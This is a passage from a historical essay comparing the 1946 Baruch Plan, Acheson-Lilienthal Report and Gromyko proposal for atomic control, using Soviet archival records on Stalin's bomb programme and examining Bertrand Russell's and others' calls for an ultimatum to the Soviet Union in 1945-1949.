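Baruch left the penalties to negotiation, asking only that they be as serious as the nations wished and as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, on the principles the Allies were then applying to Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

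Barnard and colleagues had written very little about punishment. They had designed a system meant to detect violations early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. They left the choice of action to those nations, assuming that frightened governments would know what to do. Summerscales calls this "trust-based regulation", which is unfair because Barnard and colleagues had refused to rely on any nation's promises.

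Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could use its veto to protect itself or a friendly state from punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that protection from states that broke their promise not to use atomic energy for destructive purposes, while leaving the veto unchanged in every other field. He argued that the time between a violation and a bomb would be too short for extended discussion.

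Baruch put the American obligations last. Once the control system was working, including its punishments, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones as the treaty specified, and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy. Barnard and colleagues had left the timing open. They thought the order of these steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. Acheson's committee had insisted only that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. Baruch therefore took a firm position on a point that the consultants had left for bargaining. The Atomic Archive describes his plan as reducing the American arsenal by stages, but in his speech the stages apply to the transfer of activities to the Authority, and the United States keeps its bombs until the system is working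 effectively.

### Gromyko's ban

The Soviet text was much shorter. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, asked governments to pledge never to use atomic weapons, to forbid anyone to make or store them, and to destroy all finished and unfinished weapons within three months of the convention taking effect. Within six months, they would also pass laws to punish violators severely. The convention would come into force once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members, had ratified it, and it would last indefinitely.

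Gromyko's draft ban provided for no inspectors and imposed no duty to declare ore or plants. It described a violation as a very grave crime against humanity, but left each government to prosecute offenders under its own law, and most of them would have been its own officials. Gromyko addressed control separately. A press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, lists control of the peaceful uses as the second of his two proposals, and he submitted another paper that day, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (Gromyko, 1946). But the ban did not depend on controls being ready, and the Soviet Union did not offer detailed inspection terms until 1947.

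The draft's preamble cited the existing ban on poison gas as a precedent. Summerscales points out that this ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) carried the objection that large stocks of gas had been available before and during the Second World War, and that there was little reason to expect a mere prohibition of atomic weapons to work better.

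| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses first | The United States, on theory; then every country, on its uranium and thorium | The same, with the ore survey among the Authority's earliest tasks | Nobody; the draft convention requires no declarations |
| Who disarms, and when | The United States, at a stage to be negotiated | The United States, once controls and punishments are working | Every state with bombs, within three months |
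| Who inspects | The Authority, mostly while running or licensing plants | The Authority, with a right of access for its staff | Nobody, until there is a further agreement |
| Who punishes | Other nations, alone or together | The parties, with penalties fixed by treaty and no veto | Each state, under its own criminal law |

### What each side would lose if the process stopped

All three plans look reasonably fair if everybody completes them. They differ in who is worse off when somebody walks out halfway.

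In the American sequence, the United States moved first by disclosing enough theory during the talks for other delegations to judge its proposals. Acheson's committee estimated that if the Soviet Union had then left, the United States would have lost up to a year of its lead, while the Soviet Union would have lost nothing. The talks would not have caused all of that loss. In December 1945, seven of the project's scientists had sorted its secrets into groups to release at once, release eventually or keep secret. Barnard and colleagues found that everything they needed for the talks was either already public or in the two groups for release. The scientists had recommended those releases in America's own interest, even without a treaty.

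After enough states had ratified a charter, the United States would have given the new Authority most of its remaining scientific knowledge, but not its industrial methods or the design of the bomb. If the plan had broken down at this stage, the disclosures would have helped a rival's physicists more than its engineers. The Soviet Union would have given up nothing physical by then, but it would have accepted that its own atomic programme would become illegal.

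The next stage covered raw materials and shifted the burden to the Soviet Union, for which this was the worst point for the plan to fail. Foreign geologists would travel through the country, with a right to return to any region for a fresh survey, and the Authority would take control of the mines. If the process had stopped there, the Soviet government could have taken its mines back, but foreigners would still have known how much uranium it had and where, and might have seen other potential targets for an air force. The transfer of the mines would also have interrupted the ore supply of the Soviet bomb programme. The United States would have opened its deposits too, but its bombs, bomb material and plants would have stayed where they were. The consultants also allowed that the charter might limit the Authority's freedom to move raw materials between countries in its early years.

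The United States would have run its main risk once the Authority began building plants abroad, because that work required sharing American industrial methods. If the scheme had collapsed after the methods had spread but before the new plants were running, the Soviet Union would have been much closer to a bomb, but the United States would still have had the only large working plants and, on Baruch's terms, the only bombs. If it had collapsed after a plant had opened on Soviet soil, the Soviet government could have seized the plant and, by Baruch's estimate, had a bomb in about a year. In the last stage, the United States would have disposed of its bombs and handed over its weapon designs. If the scheme had collapsed after that, both countries would have had plants but no bombs, though only the United States would have had people with long experience of making bombs.

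Gromyko's sequence put nearly all the early risk on the United States, which would have had no bombs after three months. According to Wu, this was so unwelcome in 1946 because the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April, and the government was trying to use its possession of the bomb as a substitute for troops. The draft banned weapons but not the material for them, so Hanford and Oak Ridge could legally have kept running, and the United States could have rebuilt its stock if the agreement broke down. But the Soviet Union could also have legally built reactors and enrichment plants, and nobody would have had the right to inspect them.

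### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace's complaint to Truman about the Soviet Union's two bargaining cards fits the raw-materials stage well. The survey would have revealed the Soviet supply of uranium and thorium, which was one card, and the Authority's contacts with Soviet laboratories would have revealed much of the other, the state of Soviet research. Wallace objected most to the United States judging for itself whether other countries had behaved well enough to earn the next step. He wanted it to commit to sharing its knowledge and destroying its bombs either by a stated time or in return for stated actions by other countries.

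The letter became public in September 1946, and Baruch replied that Wallace had misread the plan. He said the parties would agree on the stages in advance and write them into the treaty, so the United States could not stop the process at will. His June speech supports this reply, because he said then that the charter should either fix the stages or specify how to move from one to the next.

Baruch was right about the text, but his answer did not settle Wallace's concern about risk. A treaty can fix the order of the stages and still require the Soviet Union to open its mines long before the United States gives up a bomb. Baruch had also offered no dates. The United States would disarm when the control system was adequate and fully effective, and someone had to judge when that was. Congress added to the difficulty that summer with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which, according to Wu, forbade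 exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective safeguards existed. A treaty would have overridden the Act where the two conflicted, so the ban was not a permanent obstacle, but it did little to reassure anyone who shared Wallace's suspicion.

By December the Commission had drafted an answer to the question the foreign ministers had left open in Moscow. Kihss (1946) listed the main recommendations in *1946*, a dispatch for the New York Herald Tribune. The treaty would specify the steps of the transition, and the Commission would supervise them and decide when each was complete. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Commission took all its decisions by majority, so neither Washington nor Moscow could have held up a stage alone. This met Wallace's objection on paper,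 but the Soviet Union could usually count on only one other vote out of twelve.

### Whether the veto mattered

Acheson and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann both thought that Baruch had picked a quarrel over the veto when removing it would achieve little. If a great power broke the treaty, a United Nations vote would not make it submit. The other powers would have to threaten or fight a war, or else tolerate the violation, and a veto could not stop them from fighting. Removing the veto therefore added nothing to the real sanction, which was war or the threat of it, and gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse the plan.

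A Soviet veto would probably not have stopped governments that were ready to start a war over a secret Soviet reactor. The Commission's report noted, as Kihss recorded, that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence, which states can exercise without the Security Council's permission. Lawyers could have disputed this, because the Charter speaks of self-defence against an armed attack and a secret reactor is not one. A Council vote without a veto would have made enforcement plainly lawful and might have brought in hesitant allies.

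The argument is weaker for smaller countries. With the veto in place, the Soviet Union could have shielded Poland from penalties short of war, and the United States could have done the same for a friendly government in Latin America. Baruch's clause would have made some difference in such cases.

The plan would have been worthless if a government could veto visits to its own mines, so inspection needed separate treatment. Mexico's delegate proposed that no government should be able to obstruct inspection "through the exercise of any right of veto or otherwise". The Soviet side had by then conceded much of this. Kihss reported that Molotov had accepted during the autumn that there should be no veto over the daily work of the control bodies, and Gromyko agreed on 30 December that these bodies should decide by majority in appropriate cases. The dispute had narrowed to punishment, where Acheson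 and Lippmann thought the veto mattered least.

If the veto protected a violator as little as they argued, the Soviet Union would have lost little by giving it up except legal cover in a Council where it was heavily outnumbered. Without the veto, its opponents could have presented a war against it as the United Nations enforcing a treaty. Baruch told the Commission that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon, but a voting rule is also only words. Late in the process, a violator would have had more reason to fear other countries' forces than the voting rule, and by then the United States would have disposed of its bombs and would have needed time to make more.

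### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Commission made more progress on technical questions than the June speeches had given reason to expect. In July its first chairman, H. V. Evatt of Australia, listed three disagreements: whether to ban atomic weapons separately or as part of a general plan, what controls such a plan should include, and how the controls should relate to the United Nations. The members set these aside and asked a committee of scientists whether effective control was technically possible. On 26 September the scientists unanimously adopted a report saying that they had found no basis in the available facts for supposing that effective control was technically impossible. The Soviet scientist voted for the report but noted that the information was incomplete and that most of the conclusions were therefore hypothetical. In October the members began working through the safeguards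 that each kind of facility would need, from uranium mines to power reactors.

On 13 November the Commission resolved to report to the Security Council by the end of the year, when its membership would change. Baruch introduced his main principles as a resolution on 5 December and pressed for a decision. The drafting committee agreed on everything except the passages on the veto, and the Soviet delegate did not take part in discussing the text.

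The Commission voted on the report at Lake Success, New York, on 30 December. The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted to adopt it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home Gromyko's three objections: the report did not specifically place the control system within the Security Council's system, its veto clauses amounted to revising the Charter, and the prohibition of atomic weapons should have come first. The Dutch delegate had suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which might have shown how much of the rest the Soviet Union could accept, but he did not press for it.

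Accounts of the vote differ on the date and the body. The Australian cable reporting the result left New York at 6.25 p.m. on 30 December, so the vote cannot have taken place on 31 December, the date printed on the report and given by the Atomic Archive. The ten votes and two abstentions also rule out the Security Council, where other accounts place the vote, because it had only eleven members. The report was still on the Council's agenda on 14 February 1947, according to the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), and the Soviet Union could veto any Council decision to act on it.

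## Soviet records: whether Moscow would have accepted any offer

Gromyko raised three objections to the December 1946 report. American records cannot show whether the Soviet government would have signed if Baruch had met all three objections, because nobody in Washington knew what Stalin was telling his diplomats or his engineers.

For decades historians did not know whether Moscow would have accepted any offer. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, told the Nuclear Museum that until access improved in the late 1980s he had only official statements, opaque military literature and American government information to work from. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev noted in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that a significant share of the documents was still classified even in 1999. Sergey Radchenko later obtained telegrams from Stalin's personal papers, which Holloway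 describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The released papers are mostly orders and telegrams, so they are good evidence of what Stalin decided but contain much less about his reasons.

### What Moscow knew before Hiroshima

Early in the war, Soviet intelligence obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee told its government that an atomic bomb was feasible. According to The New York Review of Books, Holloway identifies the source as almost certainly John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in Britain. In September 1942, with German armies still advancing into the country, the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission. The decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) gave the Academy until April 1943 to report whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The Soviet project was nearly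 two years old when Bohr urged Roosevelt to approach Moscow.

Igor Kurchatov, scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, drew up requests for technical information. Intelligence officers passed them to their sources and brought back material that only he and a few colleagues could judge, according to a history of the spy networks published by the Wilson Center. One source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from Britain who worked on the American project. Stalin therefore knew that his allies were building the weapon and had chosen not to tell him. His knowledge is well documented, but historians have to infer how it affected his trust in them.

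Stalin kept the project small during the war. According to *Stalin and the Bomb* (Holloway 1994), he launched a crash programme only after the bombing of Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked. Wartime shortages may also explain the delay, but Stalin did not give the order until August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

### The orders to build the bomb

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), which put all work on uranium under a Special Committee of nine, chaired by Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief. Pyotr Kapitsa, whose letter had encouraged Bohr the year before, was a member. The committee was to build an atomic industry and produce a bomb, using uranium from the Soviet Union and from Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. Stalin barred other organisations from interfering or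 asking for information without special permission, and told Beria to organise foreign intelligence on atomic bombs.

The Soviet decision to build a bomb came three weeks before Stimson's September memorandum and ten months before Baruch's speech, so any flaws in Baruch's terms did not cause it.

The talks did not slow the work either. Gromyko proposed his ban on 19 June 1946. Two days later, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), which bears Stalin's stamp, set a timetable for a new design bureau to develop two weapons, called "jet engines" in the text: a copy of the American plutonium bomb, due for its first test by 1 January 1948, and a uranium bomb, due by 1 June. The interior ministry was to start building the site without approved plans or cost estimates.

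While Gromyko was arguing about stages, his government was planning to test a bomb in about eighteen months. Baruch's transition could have taken years, so under his plan Moscow would have given up its programme shortly before it expected to succeed. The June order shows how much Stalin would have had to give up, but it does not prove that he would have refused every agreement, because a government can keep building a weapon in case negotiations fail, as the United States was doing.

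### What Stalin told his negotiators

Radchenko's telegrams come mostly from the last three months of 1946, so they show how Moscow revised its position rather than how it drafted the June ban. The pressure to revise came partly from the Soviet side itself. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, wrote to Beria and Molotov that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought its position was weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. He also disliked the American plan and expected that any international control body would probably be American in practice, as Zaidi and Dafoe report from Holloway's book.

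In late October 1946 Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly, warning that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for leaving out control, and suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies inside the Security Council system.

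Stalin agreed two days later, in *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946). He wrote that control of an atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that inspection of general arms reductions should stop once the reductions were complete, because continuing it was "not to our advantage". He also preferred to add the American proposal on control to the Soviet one and call the result a "Russian-American proposal". When Molotov sent a revised version later that month, Stalin (1946) replied "I agree".

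Stalin accepted permanent inspection in a secret telegram to his foreign minister, where he had no foreign audience to impress, so his acceptance deserves some weight. But he was approving a sentence for a United Nations resolution, and did not have to say which sites foreigners could enter or whether they could enter before the Americans had destroyed their bombs. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or desirable. In his view, they wanted a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan, partly to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly. This is an inference about motive, but it fits the tactical advice in the telegrams.

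The Soviet fear of an American-run inspectorate also appears in private papers. *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (November 1948) allowed Soviet delegates to discuss a proposal for national quotas on atomic production, but not to agree to quotas before a ban on atomic weapons, because quotas might lead to a control body. Moscow argued that as long as there was no ban and the Americans and British had many bombs, such a body would "certainly be turned into a tool" against the Soviet Union. Someone marked the draft "approved". Moscow therefore gave its own diplomats the same reason for demanding a ban that it gave in public, though the demand may also have been good propaganda.

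### The Soviet inspection plan of June 1947

Gromyko finally proposed detailed inspection terms on 11 June 1947. Bertrand Goldschmidt, scientific adviser to the French delegation in 1947, reprinted them in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986).

Under the plan, nations would keep their own mines and plants. An International Control Commission, with the same member states as the Atomic Energy Commission, would employ inspectors chosen on an international basis. They would periodically visit the mines and plants, check accounts, weigh and analyse material, and study production as far as control required. They could carry out a special investigation if they suspected a violation of the ban. The Control Commission could also do its own research into peaceful uses, which partly answered the American worry that inspectors would fall behind the governments they watched. If it found a violation, it could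 only make recommendations to governments and to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In the discussions that followed, the Soviet delegate ruled out continuous inspection, which he said would amount to "supervision and management". He also insisted that the ban on atomic weapons take effect before governments concluded the convention creating the inspectorate, so the United States would still have had to disarm before any foreigner visited a Soviet plant.

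The majority rejected the plan on 5 April 1948, by nine votes to two, after experts from Canada, China, France and Britain had drafted the reasons. The experts wrote that the plan would not prevent governments from diverting material, offered no effective way to find secret plants and made no provision for prompt enforcement. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a country to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that others could not make them. Goldschmidt helped write these reasons and later had doubts about them.

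### Washington's mistaken date

Stalin's timetable of June 1946 was twenty months too early, but American forecasts were too late by much more. According to War on the Rocks, Groves estimated twenty years largely because he believed Soviet industry could not give its scientists the support they needed. Zaidi and Dafoe note that in a magazine in 1948 he called the comparison between the two countries "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He also thought the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium ore and could not exploit it quickly without a revolution in extraction techniques.

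Intelligence analysts, who forecast a Soviet bomb in 1953, were less dismissive. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reported that "the highest Soviet authority" was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. This was probably true. The design bureau was supposed to deliver prototypes without nuclear fuel by 1 September 1947, and the whole programme was running late, though it could be far behind Stalin's schedule and still be years ahead of the American forecast.

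The analysts also had evidence that pointed to an earlier date. By July 1949 they knew of a finished chemical plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium, according to a report released by the National Security Archive. They considered it when they set mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, but suggested that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had anything to process in it. They gave more weight to uranium supply, the error that Steury blames most. Analysts had admitted in an earlier CIA estimate that any ten-year forecast of Soviet production was "at best educated guesswork", but officials who wanted a date could easily overlook the warning.

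Goldschmidt recalls that most scientific experts had correctly calculated that the Soviets would need three to six years to build a bomb, but governments disbelieved the figure or forgot it. He recalls that many scientists also forgot that time was passing and kept thinking of the bomb as several years away.

Estimates that a Soviet bomb was a long way off reduced the pressure on Washington to offer better terms. Before the London conference of September 1945, John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, spoke to Byrnes about a direct bargain with Moscow, in which the Soviet Union would stop its bomb programme and the United States would share information on peaceful uses and promise not to use the bomb in war. Byrnes replied that it would be a "long time" before the Soviets reached the stage the Americans were at, according to James Chace's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996). Bas and Coe (2012)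 argue in *Arms Diffusion and War* that the same expectation helps explain why the United States did not use force to protect its monopoly.

### Whether an approach in 1944 could have worked

Unlike all the later proposals, Bohr's would have reached Stalin before he ordered the crash programme, when he had a small laboratory to bargain away rather than a new industry under Beria. The approach would also have given him some evidence that his allies did not mean to use the bomb against him, at a time when his spies were reporting that the allies were hiding it.

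Zaidi and Dafoe cite Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* for the view that Stalin saw "scientific exchange" as a way to extract knowledge from the Americans. This is consistent with an episode described in the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* 4 (1994), in which Soviet intelligence approached Bohr for information in 1945 and Beria reported the result to Stalin.

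Even an approach that Moscow welcomed might not have kept the Soviet programme small. Stalin expanded it after the bomb had destroyed a city, and a friendly conversation the year before would not have lessened the effect of that demonstration. An early approach could have prevented the expansion only if the two governments had agreed on controls by the summer of 1945, or if the United States had not used the bomb. Neither Bohr's supporters nor their opponents have a Soviet document showing whether Stalin would have agreed so quickly.

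### A softer plan in 1946, or another leader

Baruch could have dropped the veto clause and put dates on the American obligations with little loss to the United States. These changes would have answered Soviet complaints, but they would not have settled whether inspectors entered the Soviet Union before or after the United States gave up its bombs. In 1946 and 1947, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to come before controls. It first proposed in October 1948 that the conventions on prohibition and control take effect at the same time.

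Moscow would probably have accepted some offer, since the United States could have secured a Soviet signature by agreeing to the Soviet terms of 1947. Under those terms, the United States would have destroyed its bombs first, periodic inspection of national plants would have followed, and Soviet engineers would have kept their reactors and their experience. But the released records contain no sign of an offer that Moscow would have accepted and that would also have left it unable to build a bomb.

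Gromyko thought Moscow would have rejected any offer. He said forty years later that he had no doubt Stalin would have insisted on building his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would keep his. Holloway takes the remark from a 2009 book by Gromyko's son. It is valuable because Gromyko conducted the talks, but it is a late recollection of what another man intended. The comment about Truman also weakens Gromyko's conclusion. If Stalin wanted a bomb partly because he expected Truman to keep his, he might have chosen differently had he believed the Americans would disarm. But it is hard to see how Truman could have convinced him of that in 1946 without disarming first.

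The hardest possibility to assess is that a different leader would have accepted an offer. Zaidi and Dafoe mention that the historian Vladislav Zubok speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. That is possible, but Beria and Georgy Malenkov, two of the most powerful men around Stalin, were already on the bomb committee, and Molotov received a full copy of its founding edict. An academic review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, criticises Holloway for assuming that Stalin made every important decision himself, and says that Beria started the atomic espionage effort and first drew Stalin's attention to the British and American plans. If Beria had that much influence, Stalin's death would have changed Soviet policy less.

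### The case for a missed chance

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, partly because, in their view, Stalin did not appear to fear an arms race and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Washington wanted enough access to rule out a secret programme, and Moscow would have regarded that much access as a danger to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain might have been easier if the two countries had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces, since each could then have given up the same things. This is a problem for anyone who wants to offer controls early, because an offer made before the rival has the technology is by definition unequal.

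The account of Soviet motives depends on a few historians working from incomplete archives. The documents firmly establish that the Soviet bomb programme began before the American offer and continued during the talks. The claims that Stalin was not afraid and would have refused inspectors under any conditions are inferences from how he behaved towards an American government he distrusted.

Goldschmidt makes the best case that the West missed an opportunity. The day after Gromyko presented the 1947 plan, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chances of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He later pointed out that Moscow had offered to accept inspection of all its atomic plants, including uranium mines, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 leaves out. By early 1986, 127 states without nuclear weapons had accepted that treaty, which relied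 on the sort of periodic inspection he had helped to reject as inadequate. The American stockpile was also so small in 1948 that Washington could not have secretly kept back a significant number of bombs, though it could have a few decades later.

He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union missed a chance to limit their arsenals and remain the only nuclear powers. If negotiations on the Soviet plan had been far enough along when the Soviets tested their bomb, the two governments might have agreed to this before either had a hydrogen bomb. He does not claim that either country would have renounced the bomb in 1948.

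The comparison with the later treaty does not quite support this. States that joined it without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals. In 1947 the Soviets were asking the United States to disarm before inspection began, which the 1968 treaty required of no one. Goldschmidt also concedes that the Soviet leaders may have made the offer confident that the West would refuse it and that they would never have to admit inspectors. The majority could have tested this by agreeing to negotiate on the plan and asking Moscow to move the date of the first inspection, but they gave the plan only a few meetings and never treated it as a basis for discussion.

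## Calls for an ultimatum to the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1949

Baruch proposed penalties for states that broke the treaty, but none for a state that refused to sign it. Between 1945 and 1949, several people in Britain and the United States suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while only the Americans had the bomb. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War and would later lead campaigns against nuclear weapons.

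Later readers have often confused threatening war to obtain an agreement with expecting the threat to be enough, or with wanting war. A person can threaten war while hoping never to fight it, or while privately expecting a refusal. Someone who wants war is not seeking the other side's consent. Russell's critics have attributed all three positions to him, with some reason, because his expectations changed between 1945 and 1948.

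### What Russell wrote and said

Russell was still writing his first article on the subject, *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), when he heard about the bombing of Nagasaki. He wanted an international authority to hold all the world's uranium and have the sole right to make bombs, but he feared that neither Washington nor Moscow would agree. He then described a course he thought less desirable but less utopian, in which the Americans could use their temporary superiority to insist that every country not closely allied with them disarm. He thought that if this took one or two wars, they would be brief and end in American victory. But he expected respect for international justice to stop Washington from trying it.

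On 1 September Russell wrote to a friend, Gamel Brenan, that only an American war on Russia within two years, followed by a world empire based on the bomb, could save the world. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" this. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, reads the letter as private gloom rather than a policy.

By October Russell was closer to advocating an ultimatum. In the magazine *Cavalcade* he proposed a confederation under American leadership, which the Soviet Union could join. If it still refused after having time to consider carefully, war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". A casus belli is an event that a government cites as its reason for going to war, so Russell was prepared to look for a pretext. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) lists the conditions Russell had set for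 such a war. Persuasion had to have failed, the confederation had to be democratic and able to win without exhausting itself, and the war had to lead to a system in which wars were less likely.

Russell told the House of Lords on 28 November 1945 that the secret of the bomb was a bargaining point that would last only a few years (Hansard, *HL Deb 28 November 1945 vol 138 cc68-137*). He wanted to trade it for Soviet cooperation and made no threat. He thought the Soviets would see the danger if someone put it to them frankly. He also observed that they expected to be alone against everyone else in any dispute, so nobody should expect them to submit to a majority.

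Russell was less patient in 1946. In an article for the British journal Polemic, he compared yielding to Soviet demands with the pre-war appeasement of Hitler, which he had supported and now regretted. Five American magazines refused the article before the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed it, according to a note in *BR to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Russell, 1946).

After the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, Russell urged the countries that favoured control to form an alliance and threaten war unless Moscow joined and admitted inspectors. On 3 December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that these countries could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would agree. *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*, an N.Z.P.A. newspaper report of the speech, adds that he called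 a ban on making atomic weapons "futile".

In private Russell was less hopeful. Nine days earlier, in a letter quoted by Hayhurst, he had told Einstein that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia. Perkins concludes that Russell's public position until the end of 1947 was that the threat would probably work. That fairly describes what he told audiences, but by then he was more hopeful in public than he was with Einstein.

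By the spring of 1948, Russell did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong. Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, had sent him a paper proposing compulsory inspection of the Soviet Union. In his reply, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948* (Russell, 1948), Russell agreed with the paper and remarked that such inspection would legally be an act of war. He thought a Soviet invasion would leave western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but that war would be worthwhile even with that loss. He would still have preferred to wait if the West could hold its lines in Germany and Italy by doing so.

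Blitz partly attributes the tone of this letter to the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The full blockade began only in late June, although the Soviets had started to restrict Western military traffic in April. Russell came close to wanting war when he wrote that "Communism must be wiped out", a demand that no Soviet concession on inspection could have satisfied.

Russell made his most notorious statement at Westminster School in November 1948, when someone asked him what chance Britain would have of surviving another war. He replied that if Soviet policy did not change, the West could fight before the Soviets had bombs, fight afterwards, or submit. He ruled out submission and thought the choice between the other two was clear. In his talk he had recommended only strengthening the Western alliance, so that the Soviets would see they could not win, but newspapers reported that he had called for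 atomic war. Nigel Lawson, a pupil and future Chancellor of the Exchequer, still remembered it that way more than fifty years later.

### His denials and his admission

About a week after the talk, Russell told The Observer that he had not urged immediate war. In 1951 he admitted in the New Statesman that at the time of the Baruch Plan he had hoped threats might induce the Soviets to accept it. But in 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954.

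In 1959 John Freeman asked Bertrand Russell on BBC television whether he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Russell answered that it was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it". He said he had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviets and thought they would probably give way. He had also accepted that the West might have to fight if they did not, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

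Blitz and Perkins both think Russell's 1953 denial was correct if "preventive war" means attacking without offering terms first. They disagree about his later explanations. Russell said he had completely forgotten his earlier view, and in his autobiography he mentioned only two statements, both from 1948. Perkins counts more than a dozen public statements on Russia and war, and notes that Russell had described the view in print in 1951. He suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the peace movement, wanted to draw attention away from the Marseille letter. Blitz thinks repeated criticism led Russell to partly accept his critics' version. Perkins's explanation fits the dates better, though Russell was in his eighties and could easily have forgotten one letter among thousands.

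Bone records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn Russell's recent statements "on the desirability of a preventive war" and called such views incompatible with his presidency of the club.

### Others who spoke of force

The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* includes a memorandum that Groves wrote in January 1946. He thought that a realistic United States would let no country outside a firm alliance make or possess atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became dangerous. He considered the United States too idealistic to do this. Unlike Russell, he proposed no authority for the other country to join, so that country could avoid attack only by never starting a weapons programme. Stalin had ordered his crash programme five months earlier, so Groves's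 rule, read strictly, already required an attack. But Groves expected the Soviets to need twenty years to build a bomb, and he did not press for an attack.

Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, wanted a showdown with the Soviets over territory, not over control of atomic energy. In April 1948 the American ambassador in London, Lewis Douglas, reported that Churchill thought the West should tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed. In a speech at Llandudno that October, Churchill said more mildly that the Western nations were more likely to reach a lasting settlement without bloodshed if they stated their demands before the Soviets had the bomb too. He apparently expected the threat alone to make the Soviets comply.

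John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and worked on the bomb, is the usual example of a man who wanted war. He is supposed to have answered anyone who would bomb the Soviets tomorrow by asking "why not today?" Blitz traces the remark through two later books to an article by Clay Blair in Life magazine in February 1957, just after von Neumann's death. Blair dated it to 1950, after the Soviets had tested a bomb. The remark includes no condition that Moscow could meet to avoid an attack, and it probably reflects von Neumann's opinion fairly. But it comes from one journalist, and it is not evidence that von Neumann proposed anything to the government during the American monopoly.

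In June 1946, the month of Baruch's speech, Truman wrote himself a note, quoted by Bas and Coe, in which he planned to build up a large stock of atomic bombs, "drop one on Stalin", get the United Nations working and eventually create a free world. He also imagined calling out troops against strikers and adjourning Congress. He did none of these things, so the note is better evidence of his temper that month than of his policy.

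Perkins also contrasts Russell with the Pentagon planners who drew up secret plans for surprise atomic attacks in the late 1940s. But officers prepare for many wars that nobody has decided to start, so these plans do not show that the planners advocated war.

### Russell's argument as premises and conclusion

Russell's case, put together from his articles and speeches, runs roughly as follows:

- If two hostile powers have atomic bombs and no authority stands above them, they will sooner or later fight a war that destroys civilisation.
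- Only an international authority with a monopoly of serious weapons can prevent this.
- Persuasion alone will not bring the Soviet Union under such an authority.
- While only the West has the bomb, a threat of war will probably do so.
- If the Soviet Union refuses, the West can win a war now at a much lower cost than it would pay later.
- The West should therefore make the threat now, and carry it out if it has to.

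This conclusion depends less on the threat working than Russell's defenders suggest. If a far worse war is certain to come later, fighting now is better than waiting, even if the Soviets are sure to refuse the ultimatum. Russell could therefore lose confidence in the threat and still recommend it to Marseille. The argument is much weaker if the later war is only possible, because the West would be accepting a high chance of killing millions of people soon to avoid a war that might never happen.

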